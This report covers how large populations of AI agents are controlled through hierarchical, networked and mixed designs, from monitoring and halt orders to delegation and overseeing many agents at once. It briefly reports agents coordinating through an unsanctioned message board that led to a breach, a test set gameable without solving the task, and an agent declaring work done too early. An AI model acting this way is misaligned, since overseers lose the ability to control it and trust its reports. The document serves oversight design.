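# Control of large populations of autonomous AI agents: hierarchies, networks, and the effects of copying, shared weights and speed

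## What it means to control a population of AI agents

Controlling a population of AI agents means deciding who assigns their work, who permits their actions, who checks the results and who can stop them. One person can do all of this for a single agent but not for ten thousand, so parts of the job have to go to other people, other agents or automatic rules, and someone has to decide which part goes where. People who run firms, armies and power grids have long faced the same problem. Much of what they learned applies to AI agents, but some of it doesn't, because AI agents differ from employees and from ordinary software in ways that directly affect control.

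### Agents, weights and copies

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. The model is usually a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text, including plans and computer code. A model alone only turns an input into an output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the cycle that the surrounding software adds. The model plans a step. The software carries it out, for instance by running a program or opening a file, and feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans the next step. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or something interrupts it. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this cycle as an agent.

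The cycle also separates agents from ordinary automation. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains that automation carries out a plan fixed beforehand, while an agent draws up the plan itself. A script that restarts a server every night does only that, and an engineer can read it before it runs. An agent told to keep the server healthy might restart it, change its settings or delete old files to free up space, and nobody can review that choice before the agent makes it.

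A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it behaves. A copy is one running instance of the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run many copies at once. Each has its own memory and task, so one copy may know the details of a fault in an invoicing system while another has no information about it. Reid and colleagues therefore count each running instance as a separate agent. But copies with the same weights give similar, though not always identical, responses to the same input, so in that respect they are more like one person in many places than a group of different people.

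A population is all the agents that share a task, a system or an environment, whoever owns them. Its members need not know of one another. An agent that saves a file influences the work of any agent that later reads it, and Reid and colleagues count that as a link between them, just like a direct message. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents across departments. The agents mostly came into contact by chance, through shared documents, calendars and code.

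Populations of AI agents are already large, though the biggest published counts don't show how many copies are running. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft put the number of agents registered in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of companies' agents, at more than 50 million. In March, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* counted more than 500,000 agents inside the company, which together produced about 65,000 responses a day, or roughly one response per agent every eight days. Most of them were probably idle at any given moment. The populations known to work on one job at the same time are smaller. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematics problem.

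### The four tasks

Assigning means deciding which agent works on what. Permitting means deciding which actions an agent may take, whether by a standing rule or case by case. Checking means finding out whether the result is right and whether the agent kept within its permissions while producing it. Stopping means making an agent cease to act, even in the middle of a task.

Organisation theorists make similar distinctions. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) defines the authority structure of a workplace as "who can request, decide, approve, override, and oblige", and lists monitoring, delegation and communication as separate mechanisms. In practice, a monitoring team may see every action an agent takes but have no power to block any of them, and a manager who can shut everything down may not learn of a problem until a customer complains.

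Microsoft's tools for corporate customers divide the tasks of control among several groups. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company's security team writes the policies and its IT department enforces them when it admits a new agent. Each agent has its own identity, and the company can limit its access to what the job requires. Other software watches for signs that an agent is compromised or is handling data in a risky way, and the security team can use those signals to block its actions. The agent's assignments come from outside these teams, often from the employee using it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that within Microsoft, AI administrators, identity administrators and a group of security and compliance teams share the job. They rely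 on rules, scripts and bulk actions because nobody can review hundreds of thousands of agents by hand.

One reason to spread the tasks out is that an agent that hands out work and then checks it is judging its own plan. Banks have long kept the clerk who requests a large payment from also approving it, and Reid and colleagues include this separation of initiating from approving among the human practices that organisations can extend to agents without reinventing them. But each split adds a hand-off, which takes time. Garima Tiwari, who manages the trial of Agent 365 inside Microsoft, expected the technology to be the hardest part, Redmond Channel Partner reports, but found it harder to establish a weekly routine in which five kinds of team could look at the same facts and act together.

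An organisation chart can also mislead about who is in control. Barres and colleagues follow the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority rests partly on having the relevant knowledge. If a manager approves an agent's work after reading only the agent's summary of it, the manager keeps the formal authority, but most of the real authority has moved to the agent.

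### A company with 10,000 agents

Suppose a company maintains its software with 10,000 agents, all copies of one model. 7,000 write code, 2,500 test it and 500 deploy it to the live system that customers use. Fifty human engineers look after them, or one for every 200 agents. If every writing agent finishes one change an hour, that makes 7,000 changes an hour, or 140 for each engineer, a little over two a minute. These figures are invented, but the pace is modest. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor, a programming-tool company, has had coding agents saving 1,000 changes a second.

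Suppose customers complain that the tax on their invoices is rounded wrongly. An engineer or an orchestrator (an agent that divides a goal, hands out the parts and combines the results) could turn the complaint into a task and give it to a writing agent. Or the complaint could go on a board from which idle agents take the next item, so that no particular person or agent assigns the work.

The writing agent may change the invoicing code in a private working area, but it may not open customers' records. It also cannot put its change on the live system, because only the deploying agents have the credentials for that, and they need separate approval for anything that involves payments. So a single small repair depends both on permissions the company set months ago and on a new approval that a person or a system has to grant today.

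A testing agent checks the new code by running it on a few thousand old invoices and comparing the totals. The fifty engineers cannot read every change, because each would have to read about two a minute. They could read one in a hundred, or 70 an hour among them, and hope that the sample reveals the kinds of errors the testing agents tend to miss.

Then suppose the repair was wrong and the live system is sending bad invoices. Somebody has to issue a halt order, an instruction that makes some or all agents stop acting. It might cover the one deploying agent, every agent that works on invoicing, or all 10,000. A wide order is safer if nobody knows where the fault is, but it halts thousands of agents that were doing nothing wrong and may interrupt some deploying agents halfway through an update.

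In this company, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and can reach all of them, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. This is the easiest case, because when agents of several owners meet, each owner can halt only its own. Any problem that is hard to solve within one company will be at least as hard when there are several owners.

### Hierarchical, networked and mixed designs

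The main ways the company can arrange its 10,000 agents differ in who may message whom and who may overrule whom.

| Design | Who may message whom | Who may overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors and their own subordinates; other routes only where the designer opens them | Each agent answers to one superior, up to a single top |
| Networked | Peers, directly or through a shared record | No agent has general authority; peers settle matters among themselves |
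| Mixed | Usually peers as well as superiors | Superiors on some control tasks; peers or a shared record on the others |

A shared record is any set of files, logs or boards that all the agents can read and use to coordinate, such as the board of open complaints.

Under a hierarchical design, a lead agent for invoicing would assign the tax repair, approve the change, receive the test results and halt the work if necessary. It would report to an agent or engineer higher up. Under a networked design, a writing agent would take the repair from the board and ask, say, two other agents to review it, and the change would go ahead if neither objected. A mixed design might let agents pick their own work from the board, while an engineer approves anything that touches payments and a separate operations team decides when to halt work. Because a mixed design assigns control of each of the four tasks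 separately, two mixed designs can have very little in common.

*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) sorts systems in much the same way, from centralised through hybrid to decentralised. According to Moore, central control makes it easier to optimise the whole system but creates a single point of failure, while decentralised groups survive the loss of members but have more trouble acting coherently as they grow. Moore thinks a hybrid suits many systems best. That is a reasonable starting guess, but the taxonomy draws largely on power grids, oil fields and simulated teams, and it does not compare the designs on the same task.

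More usefully, it treats the flow of information as a separate dimension from control. Agents can have a strict order of authority and still all message one another freely. The company could let any of its 10,000 agents write to any other but allow only one lead to approve releases. A writing agent could then warn a deploying agent directly that a change looks dangerous, and the deploying agent could pass the warning on, but neither could cancel the release. Conversely, agents could be limited to messaging their immediate neighbours, with none able to give another an order.

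Confusing lines of command with message routes leads to two kinds of mistake. One is to assume that a team's leader makes its decisions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports on researchers who set teams of agents to play video games. They concluded that the teams running Anthropic's Claude models had a single leader but reached decisions more or less democratically. This impression comes from a handful of games, so it only illustrates the point. The other mistake is to assume that a communication channel is harmless if it carries no authority. In another game that Tom's Hardware describes, four agents spent 11 minutes settling who should have sole charge of one lump of fertiliser, and so created a position of authority by talking. In a more serious case, which Barres and colleagues recount, around 1,200 agents coordinated through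 an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, resulting in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Designers therefore need to plan the message routes as well as the lines of command.

### How agents differ from staff and from ordinary programs

Most of this would also apply to a company with 10,000 employees. Agents differ from employees in three ways: a company can copy them, the copies share weights, and they act fast. Ordinary programs have much the same properties, since every installation of a word processor runs identical code at high speed, but a program follows a plan that engineers can read and test before they release it. Agents share these properties with programs but make up their own plans, as employees do. This combination strains methods of control that people built for either programs or employees. Reid and colleagues also note that dismissal and legal liability,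 which deter employees, do not apply to an agent.

Copying lets one successful agent work in many jobs at once, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out. Copying matters for control because an agent that can start more copies may also multiply its permissions, so someone must also authorize the size of the population.

Because copies share weights, one flaw can appear identically in all of them. Reid and colleagues see no analogue for this in a workforce of people who think independently. Shared flaws lead to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several agents tend to make on the same cases, so they don't cancel out. A testing agent may overlook the same rounding mistake that the writing agent made, and ten approvals from such agents can provide little more evidence than one.

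Speed matters because agents may finish their work before anyone looks at it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a run in which thousands of agents went through data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, a job the researchers thought could take people months to a year. Teams at Microsoft hold weekly meetings, and more than 300 runs of that length would fit between one meeting and the next.

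## Hierarchical designs: how authority and information pass through levels

In a hierarchical design, every superior reads the orders coming down and the reports coming up, and rewrites them for the next level. Adding levels gives each superior less to read, but it also means messages are rewritten more times. Most of the theory about hierarchies is about how to balance the two.

### One cycle of delegation

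Suppose a country changes its sales tax, and an engineer at the company with 10,000 agents tells the top agent to make the software comply by the first of next month. The top agent looks through the code and divides the goal into parts, say invoices, refunds and the accounts. It gives each part to a subordinate, which may divide it again, and so on until each part is small enough for one writing agent.

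Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system of this kind at Cursor, in which agents wrote a web browser. A root planner holds all of the user's instructions and writes no code. When a planner judges that it can split its job, it starts subplanners, each fully responsible for one part and able to start its own subplanners. Workers complete the resulting tasks on their own copies of the code, without communicating with each other. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. The system ran for a week without human intervention and, at its peak, saved about 1,000 changes an hour.

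Delegation depends mostly on good instructions. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), each subordinate needs an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first Anthropic let its lead agent send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subordinate researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the tax example, the instructions for refunds would have to include the date the new rate starts, the code the agent may change and the tests the result must pass.

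Agents pass permissions down along with the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends authority attenuation, a rule that no agent may pass on broader authority than it received. If the top agent can't open customers' records, no agent at any level below it can either.

Agents send back results that are much shorter than the work that produced them. Each of Cursor's workers writes a single handoff to the planner that asked for the work, covering what it did, its concerns and any departures from the plan. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe their system with stricter limits, built at the software company Salesforce. It has seven levels, from single tool calls that take seconds up to a goal that takes a week. Each level keeps a file of limited length that summarises the level below, and the agent in charge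 may read at most forty lines of any log. They tested the system on a ten-day job, reproducing a published machine-learning result, while a person checked in once a day.

The superior then accepts the work, sends it back or ends it. Anthropic's lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it starts more subordinates or changes its strategy. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an earlier version of Cursor's system, in which a separate judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor later dropped the judge because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

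Sending work back only helps if the reviewer knows what to look for. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a reviewer with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will approve almost anything. The same guide advises a limit on attempts, after which a person takes over or the system returns its best attempt with a warning. Without a limit, a worker that can't fix a fault and a reviewer that won't accept it may repeat the cycle indefinitely. Nijkamp and colleagues set the criteria for ending an experiment before it starts, so the agent in charge only has to apply them.

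### Span and depth

The span of control is the number of agents that report directly to one superior. It determines the shape of the hierarchy, because the number of agents at any level is the product of the spans above it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) takes this relation from the economics of firms. With a span of 10, the company needs three levels between the top and its 10,000 workers, with 10, 100 and 1,000 superiors. Including the top, that makes 1,111 superiors, and an order from the top crosses four links to reach a worker. With a span of 100, the company needs only 101 superiors and an order crosses two links. In both cases the company needs more superiors than it has engineers, of whom there are fifty, so many of the superiors would have to be agents.

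Suppose each link preserves 95% of the sender's intent. About 90% is left after two links (0.95²) and 81% after four (0.95⁴).

But a wide span gives each superior more to read. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the limit was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. The system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan elsewhere. The last column of the table divides a window of this size equally among a superior's subordinates.

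| Span | Superiors over 10,000 workers | Links from top to worker | Intent that survives | Room for each report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,111 | 4 | 81% | 20,000 tokens |
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 90% | 2,000 tokens |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 20 tokens |

If a single superior oversaw everyone, each worker could report about 15 words. With a span of 100, each could report about 1,500 words, which is plenty for a routine repair but tight for a disputed one. The superior must also fit its own plan and reasoning into the same window. A larger window would raise every figure in the column by the same proportion.

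The wider tree's advantage also depends on its superiors being as careful as those in the deeper tree. If a superior skims the reports of 100 subordinates and each link preserves only 90% of a message, two links preserve 81%, about the same as four links at 95%. Reports also lose detail on the way up. At 95% a link, an order and its answer together cross eight links in the deeper tree, which preserve 66%, and four in the wider tree, which preserve 81%.

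The 95% is an assumption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the same formula with a 3% loss per link, and finds that a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of the original intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. These calculations assume that every loss is independent and permanent. Real losses also differ in how much harm they do. An agent that drops the words "from the first of next month" has passed on nearly the whole instruction but still ruined the job. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing trees, but not for predicting how often the work will go wrong.

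*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Mishin's model of a production line, in which a manager's cost is the flow of work under that manager's control, raised to a power α. If α is 1 or less, doubling the flow at most doubles the cost, and the best hierarchy has only two levels. If α is above 1, every manager should have the same span, which gets smaller as α rises but does not depend on the number of workers. Under this model with α above 1, a company that grew from 10,000 agents to a million should add levels and keep the same span. For an agent that reads short reports, α is probably close to 1 until the context window is nearly full, and then much higher.

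The right span also depends on the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, draw on studies of human organisations to argue that sensitive tasks justify closer and costlier oversight than routine ones. They also ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. The company could have one superior for every ten deploying agents, which can break the live system, and one for every hundred testing agents. It would then need 50 superiors for the 500 deploying agents and 25 for the 2,500 testing agents.

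### Simon: dividing work into nearly independent parts

Every hierarchy depends on how it divides the work. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to explain why division helps. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes only 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

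Agents are often interrupted. During the ten-day run at Salesforce, the agent in charge lost its working context 47 times. Each time, it resumed from its files, which preserved earlier work as Hora's finished units did.

Simon also describes which systems divide well. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak compared with the links inside them. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in any one room reach almost the same temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days to even out. Each part therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, so the lead agent for refunds can work for a while without consulting the lead for invoices. Over longer periods the parts do affect one another, but only in aggregate, so a superior can manage with summaries.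 A summary can still miss a serious problem in a part that hasn't settled, just as one thermometer can miss a fire in one cubicle before the room's temperature has evened out.

Simon observed that most people in an organisation deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates, which keeps the links between departments weak. AI agents are less limited in this way. An agent working on refunds can read the invoicing agents' full records in seconds, so it can handle a connection between the two tasks that no planner foresaw. The work may still be hard to divide, though. If invoices and refunds use the same rounding function, a change to it affects both, however freely the agents communicate.

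A later Cursor test, described by The Decoder, suggests how many conflicting edits a poor division of work can cause. Cursor had an old and a new version of its system rebuild SQLite, a database program. In one pair of runs, the old version split the program into 54 packages, including three separate ones for the same query language, and its agents made more than 70,000 conflicting edits. The new version settled on nine packages early and stayed below 1,000 conflicts. Cursor had also changed several other things, including how the system resolved conflicts, so the better division probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

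### Williamson: losing control across levels

According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), the economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that loss of control between levels limits the size of a firm. He defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a firm with n levels, counting the workers, the top controls aⁿ⁻¹ of what happens at the bottom, the same multiplication as in the table. Each new level multiplies the number of workers by the span, but multiplies useful output by slightly less than the span. With a span of 10 and 95% control, 10,000 workers do the useful work of about 8,100, and 100,000 do that of about 77,400. The firm still pays every worker in full, so at some depth another level costs more than it brings in.

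Williamson gave two reasons for the loss of control. The first is that retelling distorts information. He cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and ended up with a recognisable cat. The second is that a fully occupied executive can learn about a new department only by giving up detail about the old ones. Neither reason depends on anyone being lazy or dishonest, and Williamson expected control to be lost even if everyone wanted the same thing.

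Agents change the first of these premises a great deal. A file passes through four levels unchanged, so the company can attach the engineer's original request to every set of instructions. A writing agent may still misread the request, but it reads the original rather than a fourth retelling. Designers don't always want agents to have this context. Cursor, for example, keeps its workers unaware of the larger system so that they concentrate on their own tasks.

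The limit on attention changes less. If each of the 10,000 workers files a 2,000-token report, one round comes to 20 million tokens, a hundred times the capacity of a 200,000-token window. The top level can open any record but can't take in all of them at once, so something has to select which ones it reads. If the middle levels do this, the top still depends on their judgement, though it can bypass them by reading some records at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also calls for at least one agent in a chain to check against an independent source.

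In theory, middle levels are less necessary when communication takes little effort. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that centralisation is never worse than delegation if a central authority can get everyone to report what they know truthfully. Delegation gains an advantage when communication takes a lot of effort or contracts are complex. Agents can send records easily, but reading them still takes time and compute, so the argument only partly applies.

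Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. A superior with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and ends up with a worse picture. In eight of their ten simulations, each 100 decision periods long, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. But the collapses appeared only after they assumed that poor requests distort the answers more than proportionally. Under their earlier assumption of a proportional effect, control only rose and fell. The model is a reasonable argument for letting superiors look at raw records from time to time, but it hardly shows that collapse is inevitable.

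### Garicano: passing only hard problems upwards

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, a hierarchy saves the scarce time of experts. Workers solve the common problems and pass the rest up to their superiors, who solve what they can and pass up what remains, so the people who know most spend their time only on the hardest problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, survey the research that grew out of this idea and find that early evidence had confirmed many of its main implications.

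In such a hierarchy, the span depends on how much help each worker needs. Suppose a writing agent finishes one change an hour and gets stuck on 5% of them, and its superior needs six minutes to resolve each one. The agent uses 0.3 minutes of the superior's time per hour, so one superior can serve 200 agents. If the superior must also spend a minute checking each of the remaining changes, each agent uses 1.25 minutes per hour and the span falls to 48. The company's 7,000 writing agents would then need 146 superiors instead of 35.

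*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds a similar effect in a model of firms that use AI in the expert's role. The model predicts that the span of control drops suddenly when the firm adopts the AI. Workers with AI help need less knowledge of their own, so they rely on AI guidance for more problems, and human experts have to oversee those cases. But faster reading widens the span. If the superior in the example could do everything in half the time, the span would double to 96.

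The model assumes that workers recognise when a problem is too hard for them, but agents often don't. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) examines junior agents that decide when to consult a stronger model. As confidently wrong answers become more common, accuracy falls, and the juniors ask for help less often even though they need it more. The stronger model also tends to fail on the same difficult tasks as the juniors, so consulting it corrects fewer of their failures than its general ability would suggest. If the superior is another copy of the same model, it may be able to add only information the worker hasn't seen.

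Nijkamp and colleagues have a routine model do the work and a more capable tier review it, rather than relying on the worker's own judgement. Work that fails review goes back with comments, and if it fails again, it moves up to a stronger model. The ten-day job took 403 sessions with routine models and 35 with stronger ones. The design works only as well as the review, but a worker that is confidently wrong can't prevent its work from being checked.

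Agents can also share an expert's solution, whereas Garicano's workers each have to learn it separately and at a cost. In the Salesforce system, a method found by the strong model goes into the instructions for later routine tasks, so a problem that 7,000 writing agents are likely to meet may need to reach that model only once. Expert time is still expensive. In the cheapest of Cursor's SQLite runs, The Decoder reports, the planner produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for two thirds of the bill.

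### How hierarchies fail

A superior can have too much to do. At one stage Cursor gave a single agent, the executor, the jobs of planning, exploring the code, starting tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and merging their output, and deciding when the project was done. Lin reports that it paused at random, stopped launching agents, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early. Splitting up the roles helped. Cursor also tried having one agent, the integrator, check and merge everyone's changes. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for the integrator, so Cursor removed it.

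An orchestrator can also become a bottleneck for information. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a security agent that finds a flaw in a login system that also matters to an agent reviewing the system's architecture. Because the two agents have no direct contact, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. It is more likely to miss one as the number of findings it receives grows.

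Companies may make overload more likely if they let agents design the hierarchy. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchies designed by people with ones designed by language models. The variance of the span of control, which measures how unevenly subordinates are spread among managers, was 1.48 for the human designs and 7.48 for the models' designs. Adding a second model as a critic reduced the models' variance to 5.08. These hierarchies were mostly one or two levels deep, so the figures may not carry over to 10,000 agents. Even so, it would be sensible to limit how many subordinates each manager can have instead of trusting an orchestrator to share out the load.

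A mistake in the original division does more damage, because every subordinate inherits it. Cursor initially told its agents to implement the specifications for web browsers, and they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. The architecture of its first simple browser could not be extended into a full one. Lin attributes this to the initial specification, since the agents had followed their instructions well. In the SQLite test, two planners sometimes built the same thing in different places without knowing it, and more skilled workers below them could not have prevented that. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites the largest study of failures in multi-agent systems, which traced most breakdowns to poor specifications and misalignment between agents, and fewer to a lack of supervision.

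Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a subordinate agent would object to a bad plan. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking, and warn that this zone is wide in current models. Unless a request clearly breaks a rule, the agent complies, so a small misunderstanding near the top can pass through several levels unchallenged. They also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. An agent trained to follow instructions and please its user may be similarly reluctant. They propose building agents that stop and question ambiguous requests, even when these break no rule.

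It may be easier to question the plan before work starts. Nijkamp and colleagues use a reviewer that has not seen the earlier conversation and so has no stake in the plan. It made 30 reviews in ten days and reported seven critical findings. One was that a planned set of test tasks let a model satisfy the automatic checker without solving the problem, and the agent in charge rebuilt the set. This kind of review takes little work compared with what it can save. If the top agent in the tax example has the wrong starting date, correcting it takes one edit before the agent divides the work and possibly thousands afterwards.

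Summaries can also hide bad news without anyone meaning to deceive. Suppose one of ten writing agents finds that the new tax rounding will break all past refunds. Its superior reports that nine parts are done and one has an open issue. The next level up reports that invoicing is nearly complete, and the top level is told that the project is on schedule. Each summary is a fair account of the one before, but the refund problem is lost because it came from only one agent in ten, and summaries tend to keep what is true of most.

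Nijkamp and colleagues therefore don't summarise warnings from monitors, requests for a superior's decision or verdicts that an experiment should end, but pass them up in full. Over ten days, only 25 matters went up to the person in charge. A larger population would need stricter rules about what counts as urgent. If one in a hundred of the company's 10,000 agents raises an alarm in each round, the top level has 100 messages to read, which is manageable. If one in ten does, it has 1,000 and will need someone to summarise them, which brings back the original problem.

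Finally, a superior may stop working altogether. The agents below it then can't receive orders or send reports through it, and a halt order sent down the tree may not reach them. The failure of one agent just below the top cuts off 1,000 workers with a span of 10, but only 100 with a span of 100. Depth also matters, because a worker is cut off if any superior above it fails. If each superior is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, a worker is cut off 3.9% of the time in the deeper tree and 2.0% in the wider one.

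Replacing a failed agent is much easier than replacing a manager, if the agent's plan and the state of its work have been saved. In the Salesforce system, each level can detect failures in the level below. A stalled worker gets new instructions, while an automatic watchdog restarts the agent in charge from its last saved state, but stops after repeated restarts. Anthropic's 2025 system waited for every subordinate in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole job. Silent or slow agents are easy to detect, but a watchdog won't detect a superior that keeps issuing orders based on outdated information. Its subordinates will probably keep obeying until someone compares those orders with the original goal.

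## Networked designs: how agents coordinate without a superior

A networked design has no superior to overload or lose, but the agents still have to agree on who does what and which facts to act on. Computer scientists developed most of the methods for doing this decades before language models existed, using sensors and simple programs whose behaviour engineers could specify exactly. Language-model agents are less predictable, so the mathematics behind these methods is more useful for predicting how fast a group can agree than what it will agree on.

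### Claiming tasks from a shared list

The simplest arrangement is a shared board of open tasks. An idle agent picks a task, marks it as its own, does the work and records the result. If it discovers a new problem, it adds that to the board. Silverman (2026), in *Silv's AI & dev updates*, describes teams of Claude agents that coordinate through shared task lists and a mailbox.

Two agents may both see that the tax repair is free and start on it. To prevent this, the board's software has to accept the first claim and refuse any later one, and the refused agent then chooses again. At the company's pace of 7,000 changes an hour, the board handles about two successful claims a second. An ordinary database can easily do this if agents read the board and choose a task beforehand, and lock the board only while making the claim.

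Copies of one model can make this harder. Suppose 100 idle agents look at 1,000 open tasks at the same moment. If each picks at random, about 95 of them get a task on the first try. If all of them judge the same task most urgent, one gets it and 99 have to try again. A little randomness, such as showing each agent the tasks in a different order, avoids most of these collisions.

An agent may also claim a task and then crash. A lease, which is a permission that expires unless the holder renews it, puts the task back on the board. With a 15-minute lease, a crashed agent blocks a task for at most 15 minutes. But a slow agent that does not renew its lease in time loses a task it is still working on, and two agents may then edit the same code.

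The board only shares out tasks that someone has already defined, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for the ones no agent wants. Cursor tried a flat design like this, which failed, before it introduced planners. If the board goes down, none of the 10,000 agents can pick up new work.

### Leaving traces: stigmergy

Agents can also coordinate through the work itself. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for the way termites build. When a termite drops a pellet of mud on the nest, the pellet prompts another termite to add one in the same place. Ants do something similar when they lay scent on the way back from food. Other ants tend to follow the stronger scent and add their own. Ants on a shorter route return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and most of the colony ends up using that route. When the food runs out, the ants stop adding scent and the trail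 evaporates.

In the company, a writing agent that repairs the tax rounding could add a test that fails whenever an invoice is a cent off. If another agent's change to the refund code makes that test fail a month later, that agent can correct it, even though the two never exchanged a message and the first may no longer exist. Much of the coordination in a shared codebase probably works like this. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes 16 agents working on one codebase with minimal supervision. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) for about $20,000.

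Traces suit large populations because an agent reads only those it finds where it is working, so the amount it reads need not grow with the number of agents. But files stay in place until something removes them. A note that says "repair in progress, do not edit" can remain for months after the repair ends, and agents that obey it will keep avoiding a function that nobody is editing. The company should therefore give such notes an expiry date, as it does with leases. It should also record who left each note, since a note may be a mistake or a planted instruction.

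### Bidding for tasks: the contract net

With a list, the agent that posted a task has no say in who takes it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a negotiation in which both sides choose:

1. An agent with a task to hand out becomes its manager and announces it. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline.
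2. Agents that meet the conditions rank the task against others they have heard about. An idle agent bids for the one that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for more.
4. The winner, called the contractor, does the work, while the manager monitors it and processes the result.

Smith tried this in a simulation of a network that mapped road traffic. Each manager needed a mix of sensor types spread over its area, and each sensor did best with a nearby manager because that reduced communication problems. Each sensor bid to its nearest manager, and each manager chose a suitable set of sensors from the bids. In the company, the agent that found the rounding fault could announce the repair job to agents with access to the invoicing code and ask each bidder how much related work it had done recently.

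In a contract net, an agent can be the manager of one contract and the contractor on another at the same time. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. Each large task therefore creates a small hierarchy that disappears when the work is done. No agent is permanently superior to another, but every contract still has a manager who is responsible for checking the result.

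Announcements can become a burden. If the company announced each of its 7,000 hourly changes to all 7,000 writing agents, they would receive 49 million announcements an hour, or 7,000 each. If it announced each change only to the twenty agents that know the code best, they would receive 140,000, or an average of twenty each. Smith allows such limited announcements, but the manager must know roughly which agents to ask.

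The manager also depends on honest and accurate bids. A sensor can state its position exactly, but an agent's opinion of its own skill is much less reliable, so the manager would do better to choose by the agent's record on past tests. Self-interested contractors may also bid for many tasks and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol with a penalty, fixed in advance, for a contractor that doesn't finish its task. Such a penalty matters less inside one company than between agents with different owners.

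### Averaging opinions with neighbours

Sometimes the whole population needs a single answer. Suppose each deploying agent has its own estimate of how many releases an hour the live system can handle. The agents can arrive at a common figure without anyone collecting the estimates, if each repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours, meaning the agents it exchanges values with. Agent i updates its value x by the rule

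xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + h × Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

where the sum runs over its neighbours j, and h is a small step size. Take four agents in a ring, with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a step of ¼. The agent with 10 has neighbours at 20 and 40, so it moves up by ¼ × (10 + 30) and lands on 20. After one round the values are 20, 20, 30 and 30, and after two they are 22.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 27.5. The gap halves each time from then on, and the average stays at 25. *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) cites a proof by Olfati-Saber and Murray that, in the continuous version of this rule, every agent ends up at the average of the starting values.

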